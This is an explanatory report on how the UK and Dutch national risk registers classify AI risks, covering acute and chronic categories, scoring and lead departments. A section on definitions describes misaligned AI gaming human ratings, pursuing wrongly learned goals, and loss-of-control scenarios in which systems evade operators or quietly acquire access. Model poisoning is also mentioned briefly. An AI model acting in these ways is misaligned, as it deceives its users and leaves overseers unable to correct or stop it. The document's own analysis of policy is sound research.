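# How national risk registers classify the risks of advanced AI

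## How a national risk register is made

A national risk register is a government's published list of the serious risks facing the country, usually with a score for how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Scoring floods, pandemics, blackouts and terrorist attacks on the same scales lets emergency planners compare them and decide what to prepare for first. The names and methods of these registers vary between governments. The British register is convenient to study because the government publishes much of its method and a public inquiry has released part of the rest.

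The UK government says its *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) is meant to identify risks that represent many others, so that planners can prepare for consequences that different emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. For example, an evacuation plan is useful whether the cause is a burst dam or a chemical leak. The register does not forecast emergencies or list every risk.

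### Who writes it and who reads it

The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, runs the process. Other departments and agencies each assess the risks they are responsible for, with help from scientists, intelligence agencies, the devolved governments and industry. The register's readers are mostly professionals: emergency planners, charities with a role in a crisis, and businesses, especially those that run critical infrastructure. Academics also read the register so they can challenge it. The 2025 edition is not for the general public, who have a separate website with simpler advice.

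The public register draws on a classified one, the National Security Risk Assessment, which is used by central government and local resilience forums (partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies). When the UK government introduced the 2023 public register, it described that edition as the first to draw directly on the classified assessment. The government keeps two versions because people outside it need the information to prepare, but some details would help an attacker or damage a company. One way it protects these details is to group the most sensitive risks into themes and plot only each theme's average score. In 2025 it also removed the scoring chart from the entry on malicious drones. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), some highly sensitive areas are not published at all.

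A gap in a public register is weak evidence that officials have not assessed a risk in private, but much better evidence that they have not told the businesses and charities that would have to act on it.

The UK government published its newest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. It has 95 entries, made up of 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

### From candidate to plan: a river flood

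River flooding, which the register lists as "fluvial flooding", is an example of how an entry is made. Much of this account comes from an undated internal description of the classified assessment's method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released. The description still includes chronic risks, meaning long-term challenges with no single moment of emergency, so it is older than the current system and some thresholds may have changed.

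**Collecting candidates.** Departments keep their own risk registers, and the national assessment selects from these. A department that wants to add or change a risk writes a rationale and cites its sources. The reason for an addition can be a lesson from an emergency or exercise, new research, or a change in how exposed the country is. In practice, real events have a strong influence. The 2026 edition has a new entry on "digital resilience failure" that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, and another on cyber attacks against water infrastructure that follows reported attacks on the sector. River flooding easily qualifies as a candidate, since the UK government estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk from some kind of flooding.

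To pass the threshold for inclusion, a risk must meet the definition of an emergency in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or pose a serious threat to national security. (The UK government (2026) has opened a call for views on a review of that Act, so this part of the test could change.) The risk must also be plausible. For accidents and natural hazards, that generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, officials look for credible evidence that someone has the intent and the capability, and that the country is vulnerable. The harm must also be considerable, and the scenario should not duplicate another with much the same consequences.

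A cross-government steering group considers whether the consequences of each newly proposed risk are unique, whether the scenario is much more likely than similar ones already in the assessment, and what adding it would mean for planning. Proposals that fail go on a list for later review. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry document gives several reasons for putting a risk on this list, including low probability and that "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it".

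The flood's published likelihood, 1 to 5% over five years, is roughly 200 to 1,000 times the minimum required for inclusion. The minimum is also very low for a danger without precedent, but the evidence requirement is likely to be harder to meet. Officials could therefore leave such a danger out for lack of evidence, without judging it improbable. They could also leave it out because its effects resemble those of a blackout or a cyber attack that the assessment already covers.

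The owning department then describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. Departments do this for every risk so that the assessment doesn't compare a mild version of one danger with a severe version of another. For river flooding, the UK government assumes two weeks of rain and then a flood at night in a large urban area. Rivers overtop the defences and may breach them. People die, many others must leave their homes, and electricity and telecoms fail for days or weeks. The entry also describes a milder variation with fewer breaches, and a worse one in which surface water floods ground that is already saturated.

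The choice of scenario matters because people plan for the scenario chosen. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario assumed an influenza-like illness, on the theory that a plan for flu would largely work for other respiratory diseases. Since the Covid-19 pandemic, the government has said that it is changing its scenarios to include several varied versions of a risk where one would be too narrow.

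**Judging likelihood and impact.** The department estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within a set period, now five years for hazards and accidents and two years for malicious acts. It also estimates the harm under seven headings, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. For a flood, it estimates deaths, evacuations and disruption to water and power, among other things. Experts from outside the department then question the figures, point out uncertainties and help settle inconsistencies between risks. The internal method document lists ten review groups, of which the Natural Hazards Partnership is the obvious one for a flood. One group covers cyber risks and another covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but none is specifically for AI.

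A risk's likelihood and impact scores determine its position on a grid called the risk matrix. River flooding scored 3 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 out of 5 for impact in 2025, and its position is the same in 2026. In the 2025 edition, lines extending from the dot in a risk's own entry show how uncertain the assessors are. The position guides planning. Risks with the highest likelihood and impact are likely to need specific plans, while generic preparation may be enough for those near the bottom of the matrix.

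The assessment is limited because it scores only single events. It does not score scenarios in which many risks occur at once, so no dot on the matrix represents a combination of risks. Officials do record links between risks in words, noting, for example, that severe storms raise the chance of river flooding and that heavy snow makes a fuel shortage worse.

The Cabinet Office designates a lead department for each type of emergency, usually the one that already makes policy in the area. The UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, last updated in August 2023, assigns flooding in England to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, which identifies and assesses the risk, prepares for it and leads the response. The department for housing and local government then leads the recovery. Scotland, Wales and Northern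 Ireland make their own arrangements.

For the flood, this means that a forecasting centre aims to give at least three days' warning, the Environment Agency leads the operational work, and more than 100 specialist rescue teams are ready to deploy. Local forums adapt the national register to their areas in registers of their own. In Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, where some land lies below sea level, protection from river and coastal floods is a listed priority. According to the UK government's update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the Cabinet Office has also written a central operational plan for each risk classed as catastrophic, such as a pandemic.

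The department that leads on a risk usually also proposes it and writes its scenario, so a risk that falls between departments may have no obvious department to propose it. If an emergency has no clear lead department, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on who should lead and coordinates the response in the meantime. This procedure helps less with a risk that nobody has yet proposed for the register.

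### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

A register can mention AI and still leave out most of the dangers that worry AI researchers, so it helps to use a separate term for each.

*Misuse* is harm from people who use AI for harmful ends, such as a fraudster who fakes a voice or a hacker who uses a model to plan an attack. In these cases, the AI does what its user wants. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which has an advisory panel drawn from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls this "malicious use".

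*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. Developers may train a system towards an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, systems that learned from people's ratings of their answers became more persuasive to the raters without becoming more accurate. A system may also learn the wrong goal from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

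*Loss of control* is an outcome, and either of the other two can lead to it. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They say the systems would need the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The propensity could come from misalignment, or from a person who deliberately builds or instructs a system to escape oversight. The agent with the coin was misaligned, but its researchers had not lost control of it because they could switch it off.

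Other definitions are looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and doesn't require the loss to be hard to reverse. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) goes further and treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so a chatbot that bypasses one of its own safeguards technically counts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if the disruption is bad enough. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition clear enough to act on.

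The strict definition is more useful for national registers, since a misbehaving chatbot would never reach a national threshold. However, if engineers shut down a runaway system after a week of serious damage, that could well be a national emergency, yet a narrow reading of the definition would not count it as a loss of control because people regained control. Reading the definition to mean that people cannot *readily* regain control includes such cases.

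Loss of control can also be sudden or gradual. In a sudden loss, a system evades its operators, and the authorities face an incident that has a beginning and needs an urgent response. In a gradual one, people hand over decisions bit by bit until they can no longer take them back. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 gives some possible reasons for this: AI decisions may become too fast or too opaque to check, people may trust automated answers too much, and competition may push organisations to automate more than they can oversee.

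Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction between *active* loss of control, where AI systems themselves undermine human control, and *passive* loss of control, where society comes to rely on them too heavily. The two distinctions often coincide, but a misaligned system could spend months quietly acquiring access before anyone noticed, which would be both active and slow. The difference matters for a register because the method above works best for events with an identifiable date.

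### Four questions for each document

Every country's document, whatever its title, can answer the same four questions.

1. Does AI have an entry of its own? In some documents it may appear only inside entries on other subjects, such as cyber attacks or disinformation.
2. Does the government treat AI as an event or as a trend? An event has a scenario and an emergency response, as the river flood does. A trend calls for slower changes of policy.
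3. Is there a score? A government can name a danger without estimating its likelihood or impact, and then planners cannot rank it against a flood.
4. Does the text mention systems acting against human intent? A passage about criminals using AI is about misuse, and one about unreliable software is about ordinary malfunction. A yes requires some reference to misalignment, or to AI systems that evade or resist human control.

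## The difference between acute and chronic risks

The British government divides national risks into acute risks, which are events, and chronic risks, which are trends. Acute risks go into the National Risk Register, where most of them are given scores. Since 2025, chronic risks have had a separate document, without scores. The government classifies AI as a chronic risk, which affects how officials prepare for it.

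### The British definitions

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) defines acute risks as "discrete events requiring an emergency response", such as a wildfire or a biological attack. Chronic risks are lasting problems that "gradually erode our economy, community, way of life, and/or national security". The UK government reworded both definitions slightly in July 2026. Acute events are now also "time bound" and need a "sudden" response. The examples of chronic risks are climate change, antimicrobial resistance (germs evolving to survive the drugs that treat them) and the evolving impact of AI.

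These definitions separate acute from chronic risks by the harm, which is either a single event or a continuous erosion, and by the response, which is either an emergency operation or a change of policy. Speed matters less than the names suggest. The government wrote in 2023 that chronic risks "generally, but not always" take longer to appear.

Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, added a time limit in a written answer of October 2025, describing acute risks as events "likely to occur over the next two-five years" (Parallel Parliament, *Climate Change*, 2025). He can't have meant "likely" literally, since the register includes dangers with less than a 0.2% chance of happening in that period. But the period does matter. A sudden disaster that could not plausibly happen for another eight years would be too distant for the register, and it would not be a chronic risk either, because it would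 not develop gradually.

### How the register came to cover only acute risks

The classified assessment behind the register used to include both acute and chronic risks. In January 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method. The Academy's report, *Building resilience*, found that departments struggled to write a reasonable worst-case scenario for a danger that was not an event, and to quantify its impact. Some people involved likened the exercise to "comparing apples and oranges", and chronic risks confused local planners. Antimicrobial resistance, for example, is already happening, so it makes little sense to ask for the chance that it will happen at least once in the next two years.

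The Academy recommended that the assessment focus mainly on acute risks and that officials assess chronic ones through "a separate but linked process". The government removed chronic risks from the classified assessment in 2022, and the public register followed on 3 August 2023. The new edition listed 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020, but no longer had entries for climate change, antimicrobial resistance or organised crime. Short descriptions of all three, and of AI, remained in its chapter on method. Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, also counted AI among the dropped risks, although the government described it as a risk it was still examining.

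The definition of a chronic risk can determine whether a serious problem appears on the register. The government removed organised crime from the register because it now defined it as chronic, although it estimated that organised crime still cost the country at least £37 billion a year.

The government's main reason was that the register would be easier for emergency planners to use if it listed only events they might have to respond to. The government also said that chronic risks needed their own process, which it promised to set up.

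Reactions differed, partly because people were looking at different parts of the document. *National Risk Register highlights climate and biodiversity crisis as key threats* (Pashby, 2023) quoted the head of IEMA, a professional body for environmental managers, who praised the "visibility of climate and biodiversity risks". Owen reported a day later that climate change had been "dropped". Both were right in a way, because the document no longer had an entry for climate change but still had entries for the floods, heatwaves and wildfires that it makes worse.

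Robert Hall, a former executive director of Resilience First, called it a "shame" that the government had not updated its account of such serious risks (in Rowe, *UK risk register digest*, 2023). He also wanted officials to look at least ten years ahead for every risk, because a short horizon discourages discussion of emerging and very uncertain dangers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did not oppose the split between acute and chronic risks. In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), it asked for a prompt assessment of chronic risks that would include extreme ones and look 15 to 25 years ahead.

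The complaint about short horizons predates the 2023 register. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records a House of Lords debate from January 2023. One speaker called planning for climate change and artificial general intelligence inadequate, and quoted Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser: "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The 2023 register extended the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards, but kept two years for attacks.

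The UK government's argument about method is good, since a single likelihood score for climate change would mean very little. The timing is harder to defend, because the government removed chronic risks from the register 23 months before it published a replacement, the *Chronic risks analysis*, on 8 July 2025.

In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy comments on government response to COVID Inquiry Module*, a trustee welcomed the separation of acute and chronic risk assessments but said that the interaction between them "remains crucial". The UK government now requires each department to show, at every update of the register, how chronic risks such as AI contribute to the acute events that the department is responsible for.

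### The Dutch categories

The Dutch government also asks analysts to cover all hazards, but the analysts sort them differently. The main source is the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), a government-wide risk analysis by the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of research institutes and intelligence services. Most of it consists of more than 60 regular scenarios, which are short storylines that experts score for likelihood over five years and for impact on six national interests, such as physical safety and political stability.

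The analysts describe two further categories in words only, without scores.

A *slumbering threat* (*sluimerende dreiging*) has no great impact on national security now but could have a considerable one in 10 to 20 years. It may be a long-term development that gradually causes trouble, or a series of small events that look unimportant individually but add up to serious harm. There is often a tipping point after which the problem is very hard to reverse, and people may recognise that point only in hindsight.

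A *wild card* is a less obvious scenario that people can conceive of but find harder to imagine happening. Its consequences are often very uncertain, though analysts generally expect a high impact if it happens.

The first category depends on how slowly a danger builds, and the second on how hard it is to imagine. A danger can fit one category without fitting the other. For example, farmland that turns salty over 20 years is a slow danger but easy to picture, while the sudden failure of a technology that has never failed before is fast and hard to picture.

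The British scheme publishes only one category of risks without scores, chronic risks, which it defines by the gradual erosion they cause. The Academy's review found that some risks are hard to score because they are not events, and others because they are events that have never occurred, which leaves no record for estimating their likelihood. The chronic category addresses the first problem. A sudden risk without precedent has to meet the register's evidence test, stay unpublished, or come under a chronic entry on the same subject, where the label makes it look slow as well as uncertain.

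The Dutch scheme also has an awkward boundary between wild cards and regular scenarios, because the likelihood classes for regular scenarios depend partly on how imaginable experts find them. The lowest class, for a chance below 0.05% in five years, covers scenarios that experts do not consider imaginable and for which they see no concrete signs. The next covers scenarios they find "somewhat" imaginable. Analysts could therefore have scored some wild cards as very unlikely regular scenarios. Leaving them unscored reflects the uncertainty better, but planners then cannot compare a wild card with a regular scenario such as a flood.

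### What the label changes in practice

The comparison below draws on the 2023 register, the government's 2026 guide and progress report, and the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

| | Acute risk | Chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planning scenario | A reasonable worst case, sometimes with variations | Possible futures, from which readers build their own scenarios |
| Score | Usually 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact | None |
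| Responsible department | A lead department assesses the risk and plans for it | The method does not assign one |
| Exercises | National exercises for some risks | Suggested workshops for organisations |
| Review | Rolling updates | A new analysis before the end of this Parliament |

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote the analysis of chronic risks together. They used methods from futures research because they thought estimates of probability and impact worked less well for lasting, system-wide risks. Each entry describes the present situation and some ways it could develop. The analysis also includes scenarios that combine risks, for use in testing policies.

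The guidance suggests that organisations have a group pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios of how they might combine. The group follows one scenario from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond, then picks its three most important actions. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them), and firms try to hire more cybersecurity staff but cannot find enough skilled people.

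The guidance tells groups not to reject ideas as too improbable, but warns them against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives". This is sensible advice for a workshop about life in 2045, but it discourages extreme scenarios, whereas the acute method requires a department to write down the worst plausible case. A chronic risk may therefore never get an official worst case that everyone plans for.

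Unlike chronic risks, acute risks have a place in a scoring system, but their scores are not always published. CLTR pointed out that the 2023 register gave no scores for an attack on a NATO member or a conventional attack on the UK.

The UK government makes a lead department responsible for each acute risk, though CLTR complained that the 2023 register did not name these departments. Chronic risks can also have owners and plans, such as the five-year national action plan for antimicrobial resistance, but these plans come from ordinary policy. The actions in the chronic risks analysis are only examples, and the government warns that they may not represent its current policy.

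The clearest example of a national exercise is PEGASUS, a pandemic exercise that brought together national departments, devolved governments and local forums over three main days. Another, on home defence, is due in 2027. Officials also compare 23 response capabilities with planning assumptions based on the worst-case scenarios, and in 2026 they set up a team to challenge the results. Few risks will get an exercise as large as PEGASUS, but without an agreed emergency scenario it is hard to design any exercise, or to check whether the country has enough equipment and staff.

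Neither acute nor chronic risks have fixed individual review dates. Officials update the classified assessment of acute risks on a rolling basis, and the government has published new public editions in August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026. It calls the chronic analysis a "snapshot in time". The present Parliament can last until July 2029, so the next chronic analysis could come four years after the first. A gap that long probably does little harm for an ageing population, but AI can change much more in that time.

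### Climate change and antimicrobial resistance

The difference is easiest to see between climate change, a chronic risk, and a heatwave, an acute one. The UK had warmed by 1.2°C since the pre-industrial period when the government wrote the 2023 register, but emergency services cannot respond to a rise in average temperature. They can respond to a heatwave because it happens at a particular time and place. In June 2026, temperatures reached 37.3°C in Suffolk, forecasters issued a red warning, and departments coordinated their response through the government's crisis system.

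The trend still affects the event's score. The 2026 register gives its heatwave scenario a 1 to 5% chance over five years and an impact of 4 out of 5. The Academy noted that climate change makes historical probabilities less accurate, so assessors cannot estimate the likelihood from old weather records alone.

Climate tipping points are harder to classify because a system could change slowly for decades and then shift abruptly, perhaps well outside the register's five-year period. The Dutch definition of a slumbering threat allows for this. When a member of Parliament asked about tipping points in 2025, Jarvis answered that officials consider long-term trends that could change the likelihood and impact of the risks in the register. This approach covers a tipping point's effect on heatwaves, but does not treat the tipping point itself as a scenario.

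The government estimated in 2023 that antimicrobial resistance, a chronic risk, kills 7,600 people in the UK each year. The register's highest band for deaths starts at just over 1,000. An outbreak of hantavirus on the ship MV Hondius in May 2026 set off a large international and domestic response to bring home just over 20 British nationals. The difference in treatment is reasonable, because passengers on an infected ship need help immediately, while changing how doctors prescribe antibiotics takes longer-term policy rather than a crisis meeting. A risk's place on the acute list therefore reflects the kind of response it needs, and a chronic risk may well do more harm.

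Chronic risks can also make acute risks worse. During a meningitis B outbreak in Kent, local health services handed out antibiotics, which would work less well against resistant bacteria. UKHSA, the UK's health security agency, treats resistance as a "key driver" of how badly several other health risks will affect the country over the next five years.

### Three cases involving AI

AI fits partly under both labels. The government wrote in 2023 that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". CLTR gave accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of acute harm that AI could worsen.

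Gradual job loss is chronic. If employers replace workers with AI over several years, no particular day marks the start of an emergency, and the remedies include retraining, benefits and taxes. The UK government's 2026 progress report put AI's risks to jobs under "longer term challenges". Gradual job loss also fits the Dutch idea of many small events, since each round of redundancies might be too small to alarm anyone outside the firm. Job losses could still contribute to an acute event such as public disorder, but the register would then score the disorder.

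A sudden wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks would be an acute risk. For example, someone might use AI to find a critical flaw in software that a large share of websites run on, and news of the flaw might leak before the developers finish a fix. Attackers with AI might then exploit it before website owners could install the fix. The owners would have days or perhaps hours to act, so an analysis of trends published every few years could not help them.

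The 2026 register has entries that would partly cover such a wave. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists new scenarios for attacks on digital infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and for a mass IT outage like the one involving the security firm CrowdStrike. Attacks through a flaw in widely used web software would resemble the listed attacks in cause and the outage in reach. The government scores the outage scenario, which it calls "digital resilience failure", at 4 out of 5 for impact, with a 5 to 25% chance over five years. Because AI makes attacks faster and easier to launch, assessors can account for it by raising the scores of the cyber entries, without adding a separate acute entry for AI.

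The risk of an AI system escaping its operators' control could be either chronic or acute. A gradual loss of control is a slow danger with a tipping point, much like a "slumbering threat" in the Dutch scheme. A sudden loss of control that does serious damage fits the British definition of an acute risk. In the Dutch scheme it would be closer to a "wild card", because people can conceive of it but have no national emergency of that kind to learn from.

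The British government has so far given the same answer for acute and chronic AI risks. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis replied for the government that the 2025 register already referred to AI's challenges as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Emergency planners can still prepare for most chronic risks through related acute scenarios. They can plan for climate change through floods and heatwaves, antimicrobial resistance through outbreaks, and AI-assisted hacking through cyberattacks. A sudden loss of control over an AI system has no obvious equivalent. Planners could treat it as a cyberattack, but officials estimate the likelihood of an attack from the intentions and abilities of hostile people, and there might be no such people involved. They could treat it as an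 outage, but engineers respond to an outage by restarting a system, and here they would be trying to stop one.

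## AI in the United Kingdom's register and Chronic Risks Analysis

The 2023 and 2025 editions of the British government's National Risk Register cover AI mainly in the chapter on method, and neither has an entry with AI in its title. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 covers it more fully in a four-page entry.

### AI in the editions of 2020, 2023 and 2025

AI was probably a new topic in 2023, though the government's wording leaves it a little unclear whether the 2020 edition of the register included it. In 2023 the UK government introduced its four short descriptions, the last of which covered AI, as examples of chronic risks "previously found" in the register. Taken literally, this means that an earlier edition included AI. But the government noted that organised crime had featured in 2020 and made no such remark about AI, so the introductory sentence was probably just carelessly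 worded.

Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, named AI in his foreword to the 2023 edition as a technology that brings both opportunities and risks. In the chapter on method, the government wrote that advances in AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks. Its examples were that AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation, and that it could reduce economic competitiveness if "handled improperly". Neither is an acute risk by the register's own definition. A loss of competitiveness, for instance, is gradual and does not call for an emergency response. A false rumour that started a riot would be acute, but the government gave no example of that kind.

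The separate description of AI in the 2023 edition is also vague. The descriptions of climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime each include a measure of the problem, in degrees, deaths or pounds. The description of AI does not, though there may not have been much to measure in August 2023. It also names no harms, so an emergency planner could not have learned from it what to plan for. The government wrote that AI could speed up the development of medicines, that there were "a range of potential risks", and that the technology's overall effect was uncertain. The rest describes government action: a taskforce on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), a promise to host the first global summit on AI safety, a national strategy from 2021, and a planned central function to identify and monitor AI risks.

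The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* was the first edition to draw on rolling updates of the classified assessment. The government's summary of 11 key changes to the acute entries since August 2023 does not mention AI, although rolling updates might help with a technology that changes quickly. The changes included updated scenarios for cyberattacks on health care and transport, a lower likelihood of conventional attacks on infrastructure, and a higher impact for African swine fever.

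In the chapter on method, the government kept the 2023 sentence about chronic and acute implications word for word, with the same two examples. It removed the separate descriptions of AI and three other risks, and added a table of chronic risks that included "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)". The analysis behind the table was still classified, so for almost six months, until July 2025, readers could see that the government had assessed AI as a chronic risk but not what it had concluded.

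### How AI can affect the scores of other risks

AI can raise a risk's score even when the risk's title doesn't mention AI. A model that writes malicious code makes more people capable of a cyberattack, and one that finds unnoticed flaws in old software can reveal them to attackers. Assessors consider both capability and vulnerability when they estimate an attack's likelihood.

There is a good case for handling AI misuse this way. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital needs paper records, spare staff and a way to divert ambulances, whether or not AI wrote the malware. A separate entry for AI-assisted attacks would mostly repeat the entries on cyberattacks.

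The drawback is that readers cannot see how much AI has contributed. The likelihood classes are wide, so an attack could go from a 6% chance to a 24% chance, stay in the 5 to 25% class and keep the same score. For cyberattacks on infrastructure, the matrix also shows only a group average. That group had an impact score of 3 and a likelihood of 5 to 25% in both 2023 and 2025, and it has the same position in the matrix in the UK government's 2026 guide.

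In that guide, the government says AI can automate the launching of cyberattacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people attempt them. Better defences may have offset this effect, the increase may have been too small to move the group into a higher class, or the average may have hidden a rise in some individual scores. The published matrix does not show which explanation is correct.

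The register groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks by scale. In 2025 the largest attacks were in the same likelihood class as a failure of the national electricity grid. In 2026 they were in a lower class than the grid failure, although the government had warned in the meantime that people might use frontier AI to design biological weapons. The score and the warning may be consistent, because the score also covers chemical and nuclear weapons, applies only to the next two years, and depends on intelligence about particular groups. But if AI has made a large biological attack more likely, the change is not visible in the published scores.

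The government used disinformation as its example of a harm from AI. Disinformation is one of the 26 chronic risks, but it was not listed as an acute risk in the 2023 or 2025 register. It could still contribute to a scored event such as public disorder, which had a 1 to 5% likelihood and an impact score of 2 in both editions. An assessor would have to judge how much of the disorder came from false information, and how much of that information would have spread without AI.

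### AI in the 2026 edition

The edition the UK government published in July 2026 was still the latest in December. AI was much more prominent in the announcement than it had been in 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) reported that ministers had told Parliament that the speed of both AI development and climate change demanded attention. It listed seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process and the new cyberattack scenarios, and said they came "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence".

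The word "amid" associates AI with the new risks without identifying it as their cause. The government gave other reasons for some of them, such as the reported attacks on the water sector and the CrowdStrike outage. Darren Jones, the minister responsible, linked AI to cyberattacks more directly, saying that it gives criminals new ways to carry them out. Infosecurity Magazine reported that some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties.

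The new entry on democratic interference partly fills the gap on disinformation. The government's guide lists disinformation among the tactics hostile states use to weaken trust and divide communities. Assessors can therefore record the effect of AI-generated propaganda under this entry, at least when a campaign targets the democratic process.

In all these cases AI is a risk driver, meaning it makes another listed risk more likely or more harmful. According to the guide, the government monitors how AI capabilities affect the risks in the register and still classes AI itself as a chronic risk. It also requires departments to show how chronic risks contribute to acute ones. This should help with AI-assisted hacking, because a department is already responsible for each cyber risk. It helps less with an AI danger that does not resemble any existing entry, because departments start from the risks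 they already have and ask whether AI makes them worse, so they are unlikely to identify a new one.

### Why the government did not score chronic risks

The UK government refers readers to the *Chronic Risks Analysis* for AI as a risk in itself. It says the analysis does not score chronic risks because of their "systemic and enduring nature". It does not develop this argument, but AI illustrates it well.

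Some harms from AI are enduring, in the sense that they are already happening. Some AI systems produce biased decisions now, so the likelihood is 100%, and a planner could not use that score to see whether the problem was getting worse. The harm is also systemic, because much of it reaches people through other risks. An impact score for AI would have to include some of the damage from fraud, which has its own entry, and nobody knows exactly how much fraud would have happened without AI.

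The Chronic Risks Analysis instead used futures research, the structured study of how the world might change. Officials first collected literature on each risk, and experts in government and universities challenged their findings. The team used existing government scenarios to describe possible futures and held workshops to produce ideas where there were no scenarios. It then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

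Planners cannot use the Chronic Risks Analysis to rank risks. They cannot tell, for example, whether the government considers AI more dangerous than plant pests. The wording of the AI entry gives little indication of how serious the risks are, although the government writes that its terminology conveys this. The register has a probability scale on which "unlikely" means a 25 to 35% chance and "likely or probable" means 55 to 75%. The AI entry describes almost every possible harm with "could" or "may", and neither word is on that scale. It uses "likely" once, for the prediction that AI will bring huge gains in productivity.

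The argument against scores is convincing for AI as a whole but weaker for some of the harms in the entry. An attack with an AI-designed biological weapon would be an event, and the register already scores biological attacks. Futures methods, however, suit unprecedented dangers well, because workshop participants can explore a scenario without first agreeing on its probability. The register's requirement for evidence might exclude a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. The published method for chronic risks has no such requirement, so it does not explain why such a scenario would be missing.

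### What the AI entry contains

The Chronic Risks Analysis defines AI broadly, as machines that perform cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and decision-making. It then focuses on frontier AI, which it describes as highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks, but notes that many of the risks also apply to other systems. The definition includes three lasting challenges: advances that outpace safety measures, misuse, and disruption to society and the economy. For the "serious and novel security risks" that AI could bring, the analysis refers readers to the National Security Strategy and the government's plan for AI opportunities.

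The government begins the section on current evidence by stating that the computing power used to train AI models is doubling every three to four months, which would be an 8- to 16-fold increase in a year. It describes this as the current rate, although the source is a 2023 review. It also says that AI systems have become more capable as computing power has grown, and gives the examples of generating content, passing exams and making images from text prompts. Systems perform all these tasks when somebody asks them to, and none involves working for hours without supervision. The examples come from a 2023 Government Office for Science paper on the future risks of frontier AI.

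The section then briefly lists many harms. Some come from the way developers build AI. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, and the section suggests that a lack of diversity among developers can make this worse. Personal data in training sets raises concerns about privacy and copyright. Attackers can also "poison" a model by inserting harmful data to distort its outputs. Other harms come from people using AI to produce convincing disinformation, commit fraud, carry out cyberattacks and create child sexual abuse material. The section ends by noting that unequal access to AI could increase global inequality, and that its growing use could increase energy consumption.

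The government expects that frontier AI could lead businesses to combine human and AI work more often than they automate a job completely. It also says that automating cognitive tasks could disrupt many industries. It notes that income tax revenue could fall if fewer people have jobs, but does not mention that more people would also need the state's help. It considers monitoring employment trends crucial and does not estimate how many jobs are at risk.

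According to the government's analysis, advances in machine learning in the 2010s let a few large technology companies dominate because they had the data and computing power. In a separate entry on these companies' dominance, the government adds that their size in turn gives them more money to develop AI models, which concentrates the risk from AI in a few firms.

**Vulnerabilities and mitigations.** The Chronic Risks Analysis gives three example vulnerabilities. Bias could especially harm groups that are already vulnerable, repetitive jobs in fields such as finance and insurance are especially easy to automate, and progress in AI could make cyberattacks easier for newcomers. The analysis also gives three example mitigations. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced systems and advises on their risks. The NHS AI Lab brought together government, health services, universities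 and companies. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024, works on cyber resilience with universities, industry and the intelligence agencies.

The entry's examples of government action do not match its list of risks very well. The security laboratory clearly addresses cyberattacks, but none of the examples would help workers who lose their jobs, even though employment comes up in almost every part of the entry. This suggests that officials had more to report on security than on jobs, though a list of examples does not show that the government lacks a retraining policy. The entry also lists benefits of acting on the risk, including better medical diagnosis and the use of AI to predict hazards.

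The Chronic Risks Analysis says that, in the short term, AI-generated disinformation could increase mistrust of government, the media and technology companies, especially among people who have lost work. Easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models that anyone can download, could also help less sophisticated attackers. In the longer term, it is uncertain how many jobs AI will displace or create, and whether countries will enter an AI arms race as they seek economic and military advantage. The analysis doesn't attach dates to either period, so it would be hard to check later whether it was right.

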